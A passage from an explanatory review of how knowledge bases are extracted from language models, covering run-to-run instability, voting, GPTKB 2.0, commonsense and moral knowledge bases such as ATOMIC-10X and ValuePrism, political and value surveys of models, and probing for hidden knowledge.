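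But a popular entity can appear in every run while the facts about it change. Hammurabi was the seed of all ten Babylon runs, so his inclusion didn't depend on links from other entities, and the model received exactly the same prompt about him each time. It returned between 14 and 40 triples. The first two runs returned 32 and 33, with seven in common. For Ereshkigal, the goddess of the underworld, most runs contained the same ten triples. Perhaps the model can produce many facts about Hammurabi and returns a different selection each time, but can produce so few about Ereshkigal that it returns them all. A third entity, the Celestial Bull, had the same seven triples in two runs and was absent from the other eight. Three examples don't establish a pattern, and these counts treat triples as the same only if their wording matches exactly, but they suggest that how consistently an entity appears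 is separate from how stable its facts are.

### Another model or just another run?

On exact matches, switching to another model lowers the similarity of two knowledge bases only from 0.33 to 0.27. The average even flatters the comparison between models. Three models finished, with two runs each, which makes 15 pairs of runs. Three of these pairs compare a model with itself, and the formula for the average covers all pairs. If the same-model pairs had a similarity of 0.33, the 12 pairs of different models averaged about 0.26:

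(15 × 0.27 − 3 × 0.33) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.26

GPT-4.1-mini, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 learned from much the same public text, so it would make sense for them to share a core of facts about Babylon. But reruns of the same model already differ so much that there is little room for different models to differ more. Someone who extracts one knowledge base from each of two models and finds that they disagree on half the entities has learned almost nothing about the models, because two runs of either would have disagreed about as much. A fair comparison needs several runs of each model. The models do differ clearly in how many entities they return, with an average of 737 for Llama 3.3 and 1,670 for GPT-4.1-mini.

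Language is the only change whose effect clearly exceeds the noise, though the figure of 0.06 exaggerates it. The Turkish run found 412 entities and the unfinished Italian one 11,759, so their Jaccard similarity would have been only 0.035 even if the Italian list had included every Turkish entity. Machine translation adds further mismatches because it may translate two names for the same temple differently into English. The rate of semantic matches, 28.1 per cent, is still less than half the rate for reruns, so the choice of language matters for a builder who works in only one. GPTKB's prompts are in English, and so is 91.5 per cent of the content of version 1.5.

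### Voting across runs

If a single run is unreliable, a builder can repeat the crawl and keep only the triples that recur. For each topic, Giordano and Razniewski released a knowledge base of the triples that appear in at least three of the ten runs. The ten Babylon runs contain 53,320 different triples, of which 61 per cent appear in only one run. Requiring a triple to appear in at least two runs leaves 20,859, requiring three leaves 12,738, and requiring all ten leaves 1,160.

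They chose three by plotting the number of surviving triples against the number of runs required and finding the bend in the curve. The bend came at three for every topic, and that threshold also gave knowledge bases about as large as those from a single run. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't test whether the triples are true. Requiring four runs would have cut the Babylon knowledge base to 9,033 triples.

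The effect of the rule on a particular triple depends on p, the chance that one run produces it. If the runs are independent, the chance that it appears in at least three of ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹ − 45p²(1 − p)⁸

The three terms subtracted from 1 are the probabilities that the triple appears in no run, in exactly one and in exactly two. For p = 0.6 they are 0.0001, 0.0016 and 0.0106, so the triple survives with probability 0.988.

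| Chance in a single run, per cent | Survives if 3 of 10 runs must have it, per cent | Survives if 3 of 3 runs must have it, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98.8 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 32.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.01 |

Voting makes frequent triples nearly certain to enter the knowledge base and nearly eliminates the rarest ones. Compared with a single run, it improves a triple's chance of inclusion only if the triple appears in more than about 13 per cent of runs.

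Whether a triple with an intermediate probability enters the knowledge base still depends largely on chance. If two builders each ran the model ten times and voted, a triple with a 0.2 probability of appearing in any one run would end up in exactly one of their knowledge bases 44 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent if each ran the model once. For a triple with a probability of 0.6, voting reduces the figure from 48 per cent to 2 per cent, so it helps a great deal if most of the interesting facts are frequent ones.

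Giordano and Razniewski tested whether voting brings stability, but with a stricter rule than the one used for their released knowledge bases. They grouped runs 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9, and kept only the entities that appeared in all three runs of a group. Semantic matches between the three sets rose from 58.3 to 75 per cent, while the number of entities fell from about 1,670 to between 564 and 689. A three-out-of-three rule discards most of what a three-out-of-ten rule would keep (see table), so the 75 per cent figure doesn't measure the stability of the released knowledge bases.

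The vote keeps a triple that the model produces in 60 per cent of runs, whether it is true or false. Ten runs also cost ten times as much as one, which would have been about $141,000 for GPTKB 1.5.

### Accuracy and merging in GPTKB 2.0

Giordano and Razniewski did not vary the wording of the prompts or check whether the triples were true. They also left out GPTKB's merging step, so their results describe the raw output of a crawl. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) addresses merging and accuracy with a new version, GPTKB 2.0, extracted from GPT-5.1. It has 38.4 million triples and cost $6,992, but took 70 days to build.

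Version 2.0 merges entities during the crawl instead of afterwards. When "Munich" comes up as a film in which the actor Mathieu Amalric appeared, the program finds the five existing entities with the most similar names and shows a model their descriptions, along with the triple that mentioned the new name. The model can choose one of the five, mark the entity as new or mark the match as uncertain. If the entity looks new, the model writes a short description from that triple, and a further check compares this with the descriptions of entities with the same name. Later prompts for facts about the film include the description, so that the model doesn't answer about the city.

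Identifying entities by name alone would have produced 2.3 million entities, compared with 1.6 million in version 2.0. It would also have listed 365 members of the eurozone, compared with 30 in version 2.0 and 21 in reality. Of 100 merges between entities with different names that were checked by hand, nine were wrong.

The merging rule also affects what a crawl finds. Hu and colleagues ran both methods on ancient Babylon until each had 2,700 entities. In the new version, 883 entities accounted for 4,670 different names. The older method reached only 447 of those 883, because many of its questions were about the same things under other names. This suggests that Giordano and Razniewski's runs might have been more alike if they had merged entities along the way, although they used a different model.

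Human checkers judged 94.5 per cent of 200 triples from GPTKB version 2.0 to be true, and an automatic judge with web search gave 92.8 per cent on 1,000, compared with 75.5 per cent for version 1.5. Much of this improvement seems to depend on the judge seeing a description of each triple's subject. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that without the descriptions, the share of true triples fell to 80.0 per cent and the share of false ones rose from 0.5 to 7.7 per cent. For example, a running time of 164 minutes makes sense for a film called *Munich* but not for a city. Version 1.5 has no such descriptions, so 80 per cent is probably the fairer figure to compare with its 75.5, though the judging procedure also changed. The descriptions help readers know which Munich a triple is about, but this doesn't show that GPT-5.1 gets more facts right.

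The choice of model involves a trade-off between quantity and accuracy. On 100 sample entities, GPT-5.1 gave a median of 47 triples, GPT-5-mini 33 and GPT-5-nano 8. In a manual check, the smallest model, GPT-5-nano, was the most accurate, with 86.5 per cent of its triples true, compared with 83.5 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 70.5 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Hu and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 because it returned far more triples. A builder who cared only about accuracy could reasonably have picked GPT-5-nano with the same prompts, but the knowledge base would have been much smaller.

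### Reading statistics off the finished product

One attraction of a large extracted knowledge base is that a single query can cover all of it. Ghosh and colleagues counted the people in version 1.5 whose gender is recorded and found 196,000 triples for women and 168,000 for men. Wikidata has about one woman for every five men, so they concluded that OpenAI had actively corrected GPT-4.1 for gender bias.

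The count is only indirect evidence, because just 22 per cent or so of the people in version 1.5 have a recorded gender. The prompt doesn't ask for gender, and the model mentions it only for some people. If it does so more often for women, women can outnumber men in the count even when most of the people in the knowledge base are men. Something similar happened in version 1.1, where Hu and colleagues found 15,000 triples for women and 8,000 for men, although more of the entities had male first names than female ones.

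In version 2.0 the ratio is reversed, with 70,000 men and 34,000 women. GPT-5.1 may have learned about different people than GPT-4.1 did, or it may mention gender in different cases. But the extractor changed at the same time. It now puts a description of each person into the prompt, which could easily affect whether the model outputs a triple for gender. Running the new extractor on GPT-4.1 would show how much of the reversal is due to the model.

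## Commonsense and moral knowledge bases

Most triples in GPTKB are either true or false, even if nobody has checked them. For example, Marie Curie was born in only one city. Questions about commonsense knowledge, meaning what people take for granted about everyday life, can have several correct answers. Someone who misses a bus may be late for work, annoyed or wet, so an extractor that stores "late for work" in one run and "annoyed" in the next has made no mistake. On moral questions, well-informed people can give opposite answers, and no reference work settles who is right.

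Low paraphrase consistency or Jaccard similarity is harder to interpret for commonsense and moral knowledge bases. Both measures count every difference as disagreement, yet two good lists of what follows from missing a bus may share no items. Without an answer key, builders ask people whether each entry is acceptable, and the result depends on whom they ask and how they ask the question.

### ATOMIC-10X and its critic

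ATOMIC is a commonsense knowledge base written by people. Each entry is a triple of an event, a relation and an inference, such as (X attacks Y, hindered by, X is restrained). In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to write ATOMIC-10X, a version about ten times as large, for an estimated $6,000.

The researchers began with 100 well-written events from ATOMIC. Each prompt listed ten of these at random, and the largest GPT-3 continued the list, eventually producing 165,000 different events. A smaller GPT-3 then wrote ten inferences for each event under each of seven relations, following ten worked examples per relation. Both steps used nucleus sampling, drawing each word at random from the most probable candidates that together made up 90 per cent of the probability. Penalties on words already used encouraged variety. The researchers then removed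 duplicates and fragments from the roughly 12 million inferences, which left 6.46 million triples.

Three raters judged each triple in a sample on a scale from "always/often" through "sometimes/likely" to "farfetched/never". They accepted 78.5 per cent of GPT-3's triples and 86.8 per cent of ATOMIC's. To close the gap, West and colleagues collected one verdict on each of 10,000 triples and used most of them to train a classifier, called a critic. The critic estimates how likely a person is to accept a triple, and whoever builds the knowledge base chooses the score below which triples are dropped. The last column of the table gives the size multiplied by the acceptance rate.

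| Version | Triples, millions | Accepted, per cent | Accepted triples, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC, written by people | 0.6 | 86.8 | 0.5 |
| ATOMIC-10X, unfiltered | 6.5 | 78.5 | 5.1 |
| Mildest cutoff | 5.1 | 88.4 | 4.5 |
| Second cutoff | 4.4 | 91.5 | 4.0 |
| Third cutoff | 3.0 | 95.3 | 2.9 |
| Strictest cutoff | 2.5 | 96.4 | 2.4 |

The strictest cutoff removes 4 million triples, about 2.7 million of which raters would have accepted. By contrast, more than half of the triples removed by the mildest cutoff are unacceptable. Going from 3.0 to 2.5 million triples raises the acceptance rate by one percentage point, but about nine in ten of the triples removed in that step are acceptable. This may be worthwhile for someone who needs a reliable resource, but it also discards evidence of what GPT-3 associates with everyday events.

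After filtering, the share of triples that differed clearly in wording from the others rose from 68 to 80 per cent, so the remaining entries were not all bland. West and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may use stock phrasing when it writes something inconsistent.

The critic responds to awkward writing as well as to bad reasoning. Its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks acceptable triples above the rest, was 94.0, compared with 79.3 for a random ranking. A version given only the event, without the inference, reached 86.2, so nearly half of the improvement can come from detecting odd events, such as a person having "a fire in the bath". Other errors can be recognised only from the event and the inference together, as when someone can't find his shirt and, as a result, is wearing it.

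### What came from GPT-3

GPT-3 supplied most of the content. ATOMIC has only 6,200 events, and a language model trained on it predicted the text of ATOMIC-10X very poorly, so GPT-3 did much more than reword the examples it was given. The choice of model also affected quality before filtering. With the same prompts, raters accepted about 72 per cent of triples from two open models, GPT-J and T5-11B, about six points fewer than from GPT-3.

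After filtering, this difference largely disappeared. West and colleagues trained a separate critic for each source and kept the best-scoring 30 per cent of its triples. The acceptance rate was then 90.0 per cent for GPT-3, 87.8 for GPT-J, 92.2 for T5-11B and 90.0 for the human-written ATOMIC. Each figure is based on about 90 test triples, so the order means little. GPT-3 did better than the other sources under stricter filtering, reaching 100 per cent when only a tenth of the triples remained, but that figure is based on only about 30 triples. A high acceptance rate in a filtered knowledge base is therefore poor evidence about the model that generated it.

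The builders chose seven of ATOMIC's 23 relations, all concerned with causes, motives and reactions, so the absence of facts about physical objects is not evidence that GPT-3 lacks such knowledge. They also requested ten inferences for each combination of event and relation, whether or not that many sensible ones exist.

The worked examples in the prompts probably shaped the form of GPT-3's answers. In the prompt about how people feel, nine of the ten examples end in a single adjective, as in "Sydney feels tired". GPT-3's roughly one million triples for this relation contain only about 2,000 different answers, averaging 1.8 words. The 62,000 triples that people wrote contain about 12,000 different answers, averaging 4.0 words. But the examples can't be the whole explanation. The examples for how others see a person are all single adjectives too, yet GPT-3's answers for that relation averaged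 2.7 words, longer than people's.

The raters' contribution is harder to isolate. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). In another round of rating, which used events from ATOMIC instead of GPT-3, GPT-3's acceptance rate was 73.3 per cent instead of 78.5. West and colleagues attribute the difference to the change in events and to variation among raters. The difference of about five percentage points is almost as large as the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-J.

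Raters' approval also doesn't guarantee that a triple is useful. *CAR* (2023) reports on question-answering models trained on ATOMIC-10X filtered at critic thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. Stricter filtering brought only marginal gains, and training on ATOMIC-10X alone did not beat training on the much smaller ATOMIC.

### Changing the examples a model learns from

Examples have more influence when the builder trains the model on them. *COMET* (2019) introduced this approach by training a language model on existing commonsense triples to supply the object for a new subject and relation. Because training changes the model, this is not strictly extraction, but it allows a clean comparison between the model's influence and the builder's.

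Nguyen and Razniewski (2021), in *Materialized Knowledge Bases from Commonsense Transformers*, trained GPT-2 XL and BART on each of two sources: ConceptNet, built mostly by volunteers and crowdworkers, and Ascent++, extracted automatically from web pages. For each of 10,926 subjects and 13 relations, they stored each trained model's ten highest-ranked completions. Raters then judged 500 triples from each knowledge base for typicality (how true they are) and another 500 for saliency (how relevant they are).

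| Model | Trained on | Typical, per cent | Salient, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ConceptNet | 66.6 | 63.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | Ascent++ | 57.2 | 37.2 |
| BART | ConceptNet | 72.6 | 63.4 |
| BART | Ascent++ | 69.8 | 50.6 |

Switching the source of the training triples changed saliency by 27 points for GPT-2 XL and 13 for BART. With ConceptNet as the source, switching the model changed it by less than half a point. Typicality depended somewhat more on the model. This makes sense if a model mainly learns from the triples which kinds of facts are worth mentioning, while the truth of the facts it generates depends more on what it learned earlier.

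Two of Nguyen and Razniewski's examples show that varied completions can be useful or wrong. ConceptNet lists one location for a rabbit, a meadow. Both models trained on it added the wilderness, a zoo, a cage and a pet shop, all correct. GPT-2 XL's top answer for the number of wheels on a bicycle was four, ahead of two, three and twelve. Keeping ten completions therefore adds correct locations for the rabbit but contradictory wheel counts for the bicycle. A builder could set a different limit for each relation, but someone would first have to decide which relations have only one right answer.

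### ValuePrism

Moral knowledge bases can avoid some contradictions by storing considerations instead of verdicts. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) extracted one such knowledge base, ValuePrism, from GPT-4 in *Value Kaleidoscope*. It holds 218,000 values, rights and duties attached to 31,000 situations, and each of these entries has a label for whether it supports the action, opposes it or could do either. If the action is lying to protect a friend's feelings, ValuePrism can correctly list honesty as opposing it and the friend's well-being as supporting it.

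The situations in ValuePrism came from questions people typed into a demonstration of Delphi, a system that gives moral judgements. Sorensen and colleagues selected them from 1.3 million queries and cut the share of toxic or sexual ones to 5 per cent. The largest group, with 732 situations, is about stealing bread to relieve hunger. The most frequent duties in ValuePrism therefore partly reflect what Delphi's visitors found amusing or troubling to ask.

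All three raters approved 91 per cent of the items that Sorensen and colleagues gave them. The raters had to accept a consideration if somebody else could find it reasonable, even if they disagreed with it. In a second survey, 613 Americans reported whether they personally agreed, and average agreement was 81 per cent. Agreement was far lower for some items, with only 8 per cent accepting that a tenant might owe a landlord a tip out of gratitude. These figures are compatible because a collection meant to represent many outlooks should contain items that most people reject.

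The two surveys also gave very different estimates of how often ValuePrism leaves something out. Raters in the first proposed a missing value, right or duty 0.35 per cent of the time, while participants in the second reported a missing perspective 30 per cent of the time. The first survey had an optional box for additions, which paid workers have little reason to fill in. The second asked people directly whether the list left out an opinion they held. Many of them wrote only "Yes" or something that did not fit the three categories, so 30 per cent is probably too high. The true figure could lie almost anywhere between the two.

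Sorensen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Kaleido, on ValuePrism. It generates 100 candidates for a situation and filters them, and the builder can adjust the filters to make the list longer or shorter. When the lists averaged 11.1 items, raters preferred Kaleido's coverage to GPT-4's in 86.1 per cent of comparisons. This fell to 27.4 per cent when the same model's lists averaged 5.0 items, and raters' overall preference for Kaleido fell from 58.0 to 39.0 per cent. A length setting can therefore strongly affect how complete an extracted moral outlook appears.

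Kaleido's relevance score has a similar limitation. The model learned to produce it by predicting whether GPT-4 had listed a value for a situation, and the score correlates only weakly (about 0.3) with the share of people who consider the value relevant.

### Asking for a verdict

Many other researchers ask models for verdicts on moral and political questions and treat the answers as the models' opinions. They often use the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions, such as that the rich pay too much tax. The four answers range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had used prompts intended to force a choice.

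Models often did not choose a side when the prompt did not force them to. Three of the four GPT versions that Röttger and colleagues tried gave no valid answer to any proposition, and the model that answered most often, a version of Mistral, gave valid answers to about three quarters. Of the 100 invalid responses they read, 63 gave arguments for both sides and only 6 were plain refusals. Forcing an answer discards those arguments and records a position that the model had not taken.

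They then reworded the question that introduced each proposition in ten slightly different ways, using temperature zero and a prompt that forced a choice. GPT-3.5's answer changed between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". Ten wordings give many opportunities for a reversal, so two wordings picked at random would disagree on fewer propositions. The reversals are still a serious problem for a knowledge base that stores one answer per proposition.

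The overall political direction was more stable. Both models stayed on the economic left and the libertarian side under every wording, although their positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. Similarly, average accuracy in the factual tests barely changed while individual answers did. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the political test partly on the grounds that the direction is stable, citing Rozado's finding that models lean the same way on different political questionnaires. However, questionnaires that all demand a choice could share a bias, so their agreement doesn't show that a model would lean the same way in ordinary conversation. Röttger and colleagues found that answers changed again when models could write freely.

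*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion. With some exceptions, models were relatively consistent across paraphrases, translations, question formats and related questions on the same topic, and about as consistent as the human participants. This conflicts only partly with the results of Röttger and colleagues, who found reversals concentrated in a subset of propositions. A model can be consistent on most questions but unreliable on the few that a researcher cares about. If people also change their answers when a question changes slightly, some of the instability comes from the subject matter.

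Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether a model's apparent cultural outlook stays stable when the survey design changes, whether agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They conclude that current methods of surveying models' cultural outlook have significant limitations. The second test matters most to someone building a knowledge base who generalises from a few answers, because even perfectly stable answers on family life may not predict answers on religion.

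Prompt sensitivity also depends on the type of question. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compares five wordings of each task using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient was 9.3 per cent for a questionnaire in which models describe their own values, and 2.5 per cent for decisions in concrete scenarios. Asking about scenarios may therefore be a better way to build a moral knowledge base. But these summary figures can hide changes that cancel out. Language models, told to make the prompt clear, also wrote all five versions, so prompts written by people building knowledge bases probably vary more.

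### Do the answers form coherent preferences?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) presents the strongest case that models' value judgements form a system. Its researchers made models choose between pairs of outcomes and then fitted a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the model favours it. In the version they used, each outcome has a utility μ and a noise level σ, and the probability of choosing A over B is

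P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If A has a utility of 1.0, B has a utility of 0.2 and both noise levels are 1, the model should choose A about 71 per cent of the time. A good fit means that one ranking accounts for most of the choices. A model that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would fit badly. The researchers found that the fit improved as models became more capable, and concluded that coherent values emerge with scale.

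The basic result holds in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) applies the same procedure to seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Utilities fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the others on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and topic. The choices are therefore not random, but the study reports a gap between these preferences and what the models do when an outcome is offered as an incentive.

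A good fit to a utility function also doesn't show why a model ranks outcomes as it does. The preferences of a model that always picked the more cheerfully worded outcome would fit a utility function very well. To test for values, researchers have to change the outcomes or the setting and see whether the preferences change as they should.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests whether models' values are coherent, using 100 "ladders" of statements that increase in some respect at each step. An invented example would be a charity that feeds a village for a day, a month or a year. The model compares each statement with 30 others, and if it values what the ladder measures, it should choose the higher statements more often. The models were less coherent on this test than earlier work had suggested, and reasoning before answering seemed to matter more than model size. The test is valuable because it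 allows some answers to be judged wrong even when people disagree about values. People may disagree about how much feeding a village matters compared with building a school, but a model that values feeding the village should not prefer a month of food to a year.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that varying the context in which models were working changed how they ranked countries. The researchers extended the test to fitted utilities and "exchange rates", such as how many American lives a model treats as equal to one Japanese life. Calculating these rates requires a zero point for utility, because adding the same number to every utility changes the rates but not the predicted choices. The researchers set the zero point at the outcome "no change". Exchange rates stored in a knowledge base would therefore depend on the choice of zero point as well as on the context of the questions.

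Both sides can be largely right, because a model's choices can be predictable within one set of prompts but follow a different order under another. That predictability supports storing a ranking in a knowledge base, provided that the builder stores the prompt and context with it.

### Ambiguous question or unstable extractor?

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, developed a way to separate variation caused by a question's form from variation between repeated answers to the same form. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 of these, raters had found one action clearly preferable, such as stopping for a pedestrian instead of hitting them. The other 680 were dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. They presented each scenario in three formats, with the options in both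 orders, and sampled several answers to each version at a temperature of 1.

They measured the spread of the answers by entropy, here between 0 bits (always the same action) and 1 (an even split). With all forms weighted equally, it divides much as the variance did for Curie's birthplace:

total entropy = average entropy within each form + disagreement between forms

Suppose two forms of the question about the mother give the following chances that a model refuses to help. The figures are invented.

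| Form 1, per cent | Form 2, per cent | Total entropy | Within forms | Between forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 50 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

A builder who pooled all the answers would see an even split in both of the first two rows. In the first row, the model is split between the answers for every form of the question. In the second, it is certain of its answer each time, but that answer depends on the form of the question.

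A model can be uncertain in every form of a question even when the question isn't ambiguous. Some small models from Google and BigScience were uncertain in every form about scenarios that people found easy, probably because the models were too weak to answer. Three small OpenAI models were uncertain overall because each form produced a confident answer but the answers differed. On the dilemmas, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and a few others had clear preferences that mostly stayed the same when the form changed. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback produced these preferences. One therefore has to ask people whether a question is ambiguous, since a model's uncertainty or consistency isn't a reliable sign.

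The method also depends on how refusals are treated. If a model declined to answer, Scherrer and colleagues told it not to, and if a question form still produced no valid answer, they recorded 50 per cent for each action. This makes a refusal look like an evenly divided opinion, although the model may have declined because of a rule about sensitive topics.

These models date from 2023, but the same dilemmas still produce unstable verdicts. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that reversing the options changed the verdict in 14.3 per cent of pairs. Training a model to argue moral cases reduced this to 6.6 per cent. Adding four arbitrary worked examples to the original model's prompt reduced it to 4.3 per cent, and carefully chosen examples reduced it to 2.1 per cent, so at least some of the variation came from the extraction method. In a separate test on personal conflicts, the trained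 model sided with the narrator whichever party told the story in 44.0 per cent of cases, compared with 45.3 per cent before training. A knowledge base built from those answers could record both parties to a quarrel as right, and reordering the options would not reveal this.

The effect of changing the narrator is harder to interpret than the effect of changing the order. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) draws on 129,156 judgements about everyday disputes by four models, including GPT-4.1. In 37.9 per cent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial edits but changed with the point of view. The conflict was meant to stay the same, so one can count the change as an error. But a person who hears a story in the first person may reasonably wonder what the teller has left out, and could therefore judge it differently.

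Adding missing facts can resolve some of the uncertainty. When Sorensen and colleagues gave Kaleido the situation "Leticia kisses Marco", it labelled consent as a value that could support or oppose the kiss. When they added that Marco does not agree, it labelled consent as opposing the kiss. If answers to such a question still change with the wording after the knowledge base's builder has supplied the relevant facts, the extractor is the more likely cause. People who know all the facts will still disagree about some dilemmas because they weigh those facts differently, and for these a knowledge base can store both answers with the reasons for each.

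## Knowledge the model holds but does not state

When a fact is missing from an extracted knowledge base, the model may lack it, or the prompt may have failed to bring it out. Rewording the prompt recovers some missing facts. Researchers who can run a model on their own machines can also examine the hidden states inside its layers. If they can identify the right answer better from these states than from the model's outputs, the fact counts as hidden knowledge.

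### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They take a question, its right answers (which may be several names for one thing) and a set of plausible wrong answers, and use the model to give every answer a score. They then compare each right answer with each wrong one:

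K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

A tie counts as a failure. The full definition averages K over all paraphrases of the question, and a model has perfect knowledge of a fact if K is 1. K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question, so a scoring method can't raise K by telling easy questions from hard ones.

Three of the scores they tested are external, meaning that they use only the probabilities the model outputs. One is the probability of the answer, and another is the same probability adjusted for the answer's length. The third, P(True), is the probability that the model picks "correct" when the prompt shows it the question with a proposed answer. The internal score comes from a probe, a small classifier that reads the hidden state h after the model has processed the question and the answer:

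p(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

The probe learns the weights w and b from answers already marked right or wrong. A model has hidden knowledge if the probe's average K exceeds that of every external score by more than chance would explain.

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table shows the scores Google's Gemma 2 gave two right answers and three wrong ones.

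| Answer | Right? | Probability | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
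| K | | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Two right and three wrong answers make six right-wrong pairs. On P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than "BMW" and "BMW engines" but ties with "BMW Group", and "Volvo" scores higher than only "BMW engines", so K is 3/6. The probe ranks both right answers above all three wrong ones, so its K is 6/6.

The published example has a fourth wrong answer, Stellantis, to which P(True) gives almost zero. Including it raises K for P(True) from 0.50 to 0.63 without any change in the model, so K depends partly on how hard the wrong answers are to reject. A perfect ranking also isn't enough to decide which answers to store. The probe gives its highest-scoring answer only 0.465, so a builder who kept answers above 0.5 would keep none of these.

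### Answers that never appear

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers left out birthplaces because a correct answer can name either a city or a country. For each question, they collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and had another language model grade them. They added the reference answer when it was missing from the samples, as it was for 64 per cent of questions.

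The probe had a higher average K than any external score for every model and every relation. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher than that of the best external score (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The lead was 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and it did especially well with Llama. Asking a model to check answers can therefore recover some of what it fails to write, without looking inside it.

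For 56 per cent of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right. Yet for 9 per cent of all questions, or about one in six of those without a right sample, the probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong one. The share falls to 7.2 per cent if only cases where the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 per cent are counted. Luck is unlikely to explain these results, because the models produced roughly 200 different wrong answers per question about spouses, and a random ranking would almost never put the right answer first.

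The probe may still be detecting whether a name is real rather than whether the answer is correct. The reference answers name real authors and companies, whereas some of the samples are presumably garbled or invented names. Adding real but wrong authors to the candidates would test this.

The immediate gain for a builder is small. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy to 23.7 per cent, from 21.2 per cent with greedy decoding. Accuracy would have reached 32.0 per cent if the reference answer had always been among the candidates, but a builder doesn't have the reference answer to add. Probing also requires access to hidden states, which OpenAI's online service does not provide for models such as GPT-4.1.

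How much knowledge counts as hidden also depends on the prompt. The definition covers all paraphrases of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question to save computation, and they acknowledge that a carefully crafted instruction might have done much better. The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and they tried three. The 40 per cent is therefore the probe's lead over three ways of reading the output under one wording, and a better prompt could reduce it.

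### Stored but hard to retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how a model can store a fact but fail to give it when asked. To control everything the model read, they invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, and trained small models from scratch on six-sentence biographies of them. They then trained the models further on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half.

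When each person had one biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models learned the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large, trained on every biography 1,350 times, also failed. With five biographies per person that varied in wording and order, accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent.

Varying the sentence order mattered more than varying the wording. Five differently worded biographies in a fixed order gave about 41 per cent, while the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70 per cent.

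To help explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a classifier to predict a person's employer from the model's hidden state at various points in the person's biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the prediction was right about 2 per cent of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer's name. This model had apparently linked the employer to the whole preceding text, as in "the person born on this date who studied at this university works at Meta". In the model trained on varied biographies, the prediction was nearly always right as soon as the person's name had appeared.

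The birth date supports the same explanation. It always came straight after the name in the single biographies, and it was the only fact the model could often recall, with 33 per cent accuracy. The place of work was the hardest to recall across the training sets. It depended entirely on the employer, so the model could learn that Meta is in Menlo Park without linking Menlo Park to anyone who worked there.

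A crawl like GPTKB's prompts the model with little more than a name, so the crawl should mainly retrieve facts that the model has linked to that name. If only one passage in the training data described an obscure official, prompting the model with the passage's opening sentences might get it to name the official's employer when a direct question would not. Whether the model counts as knowing the employer then depends on which prompts one allows.

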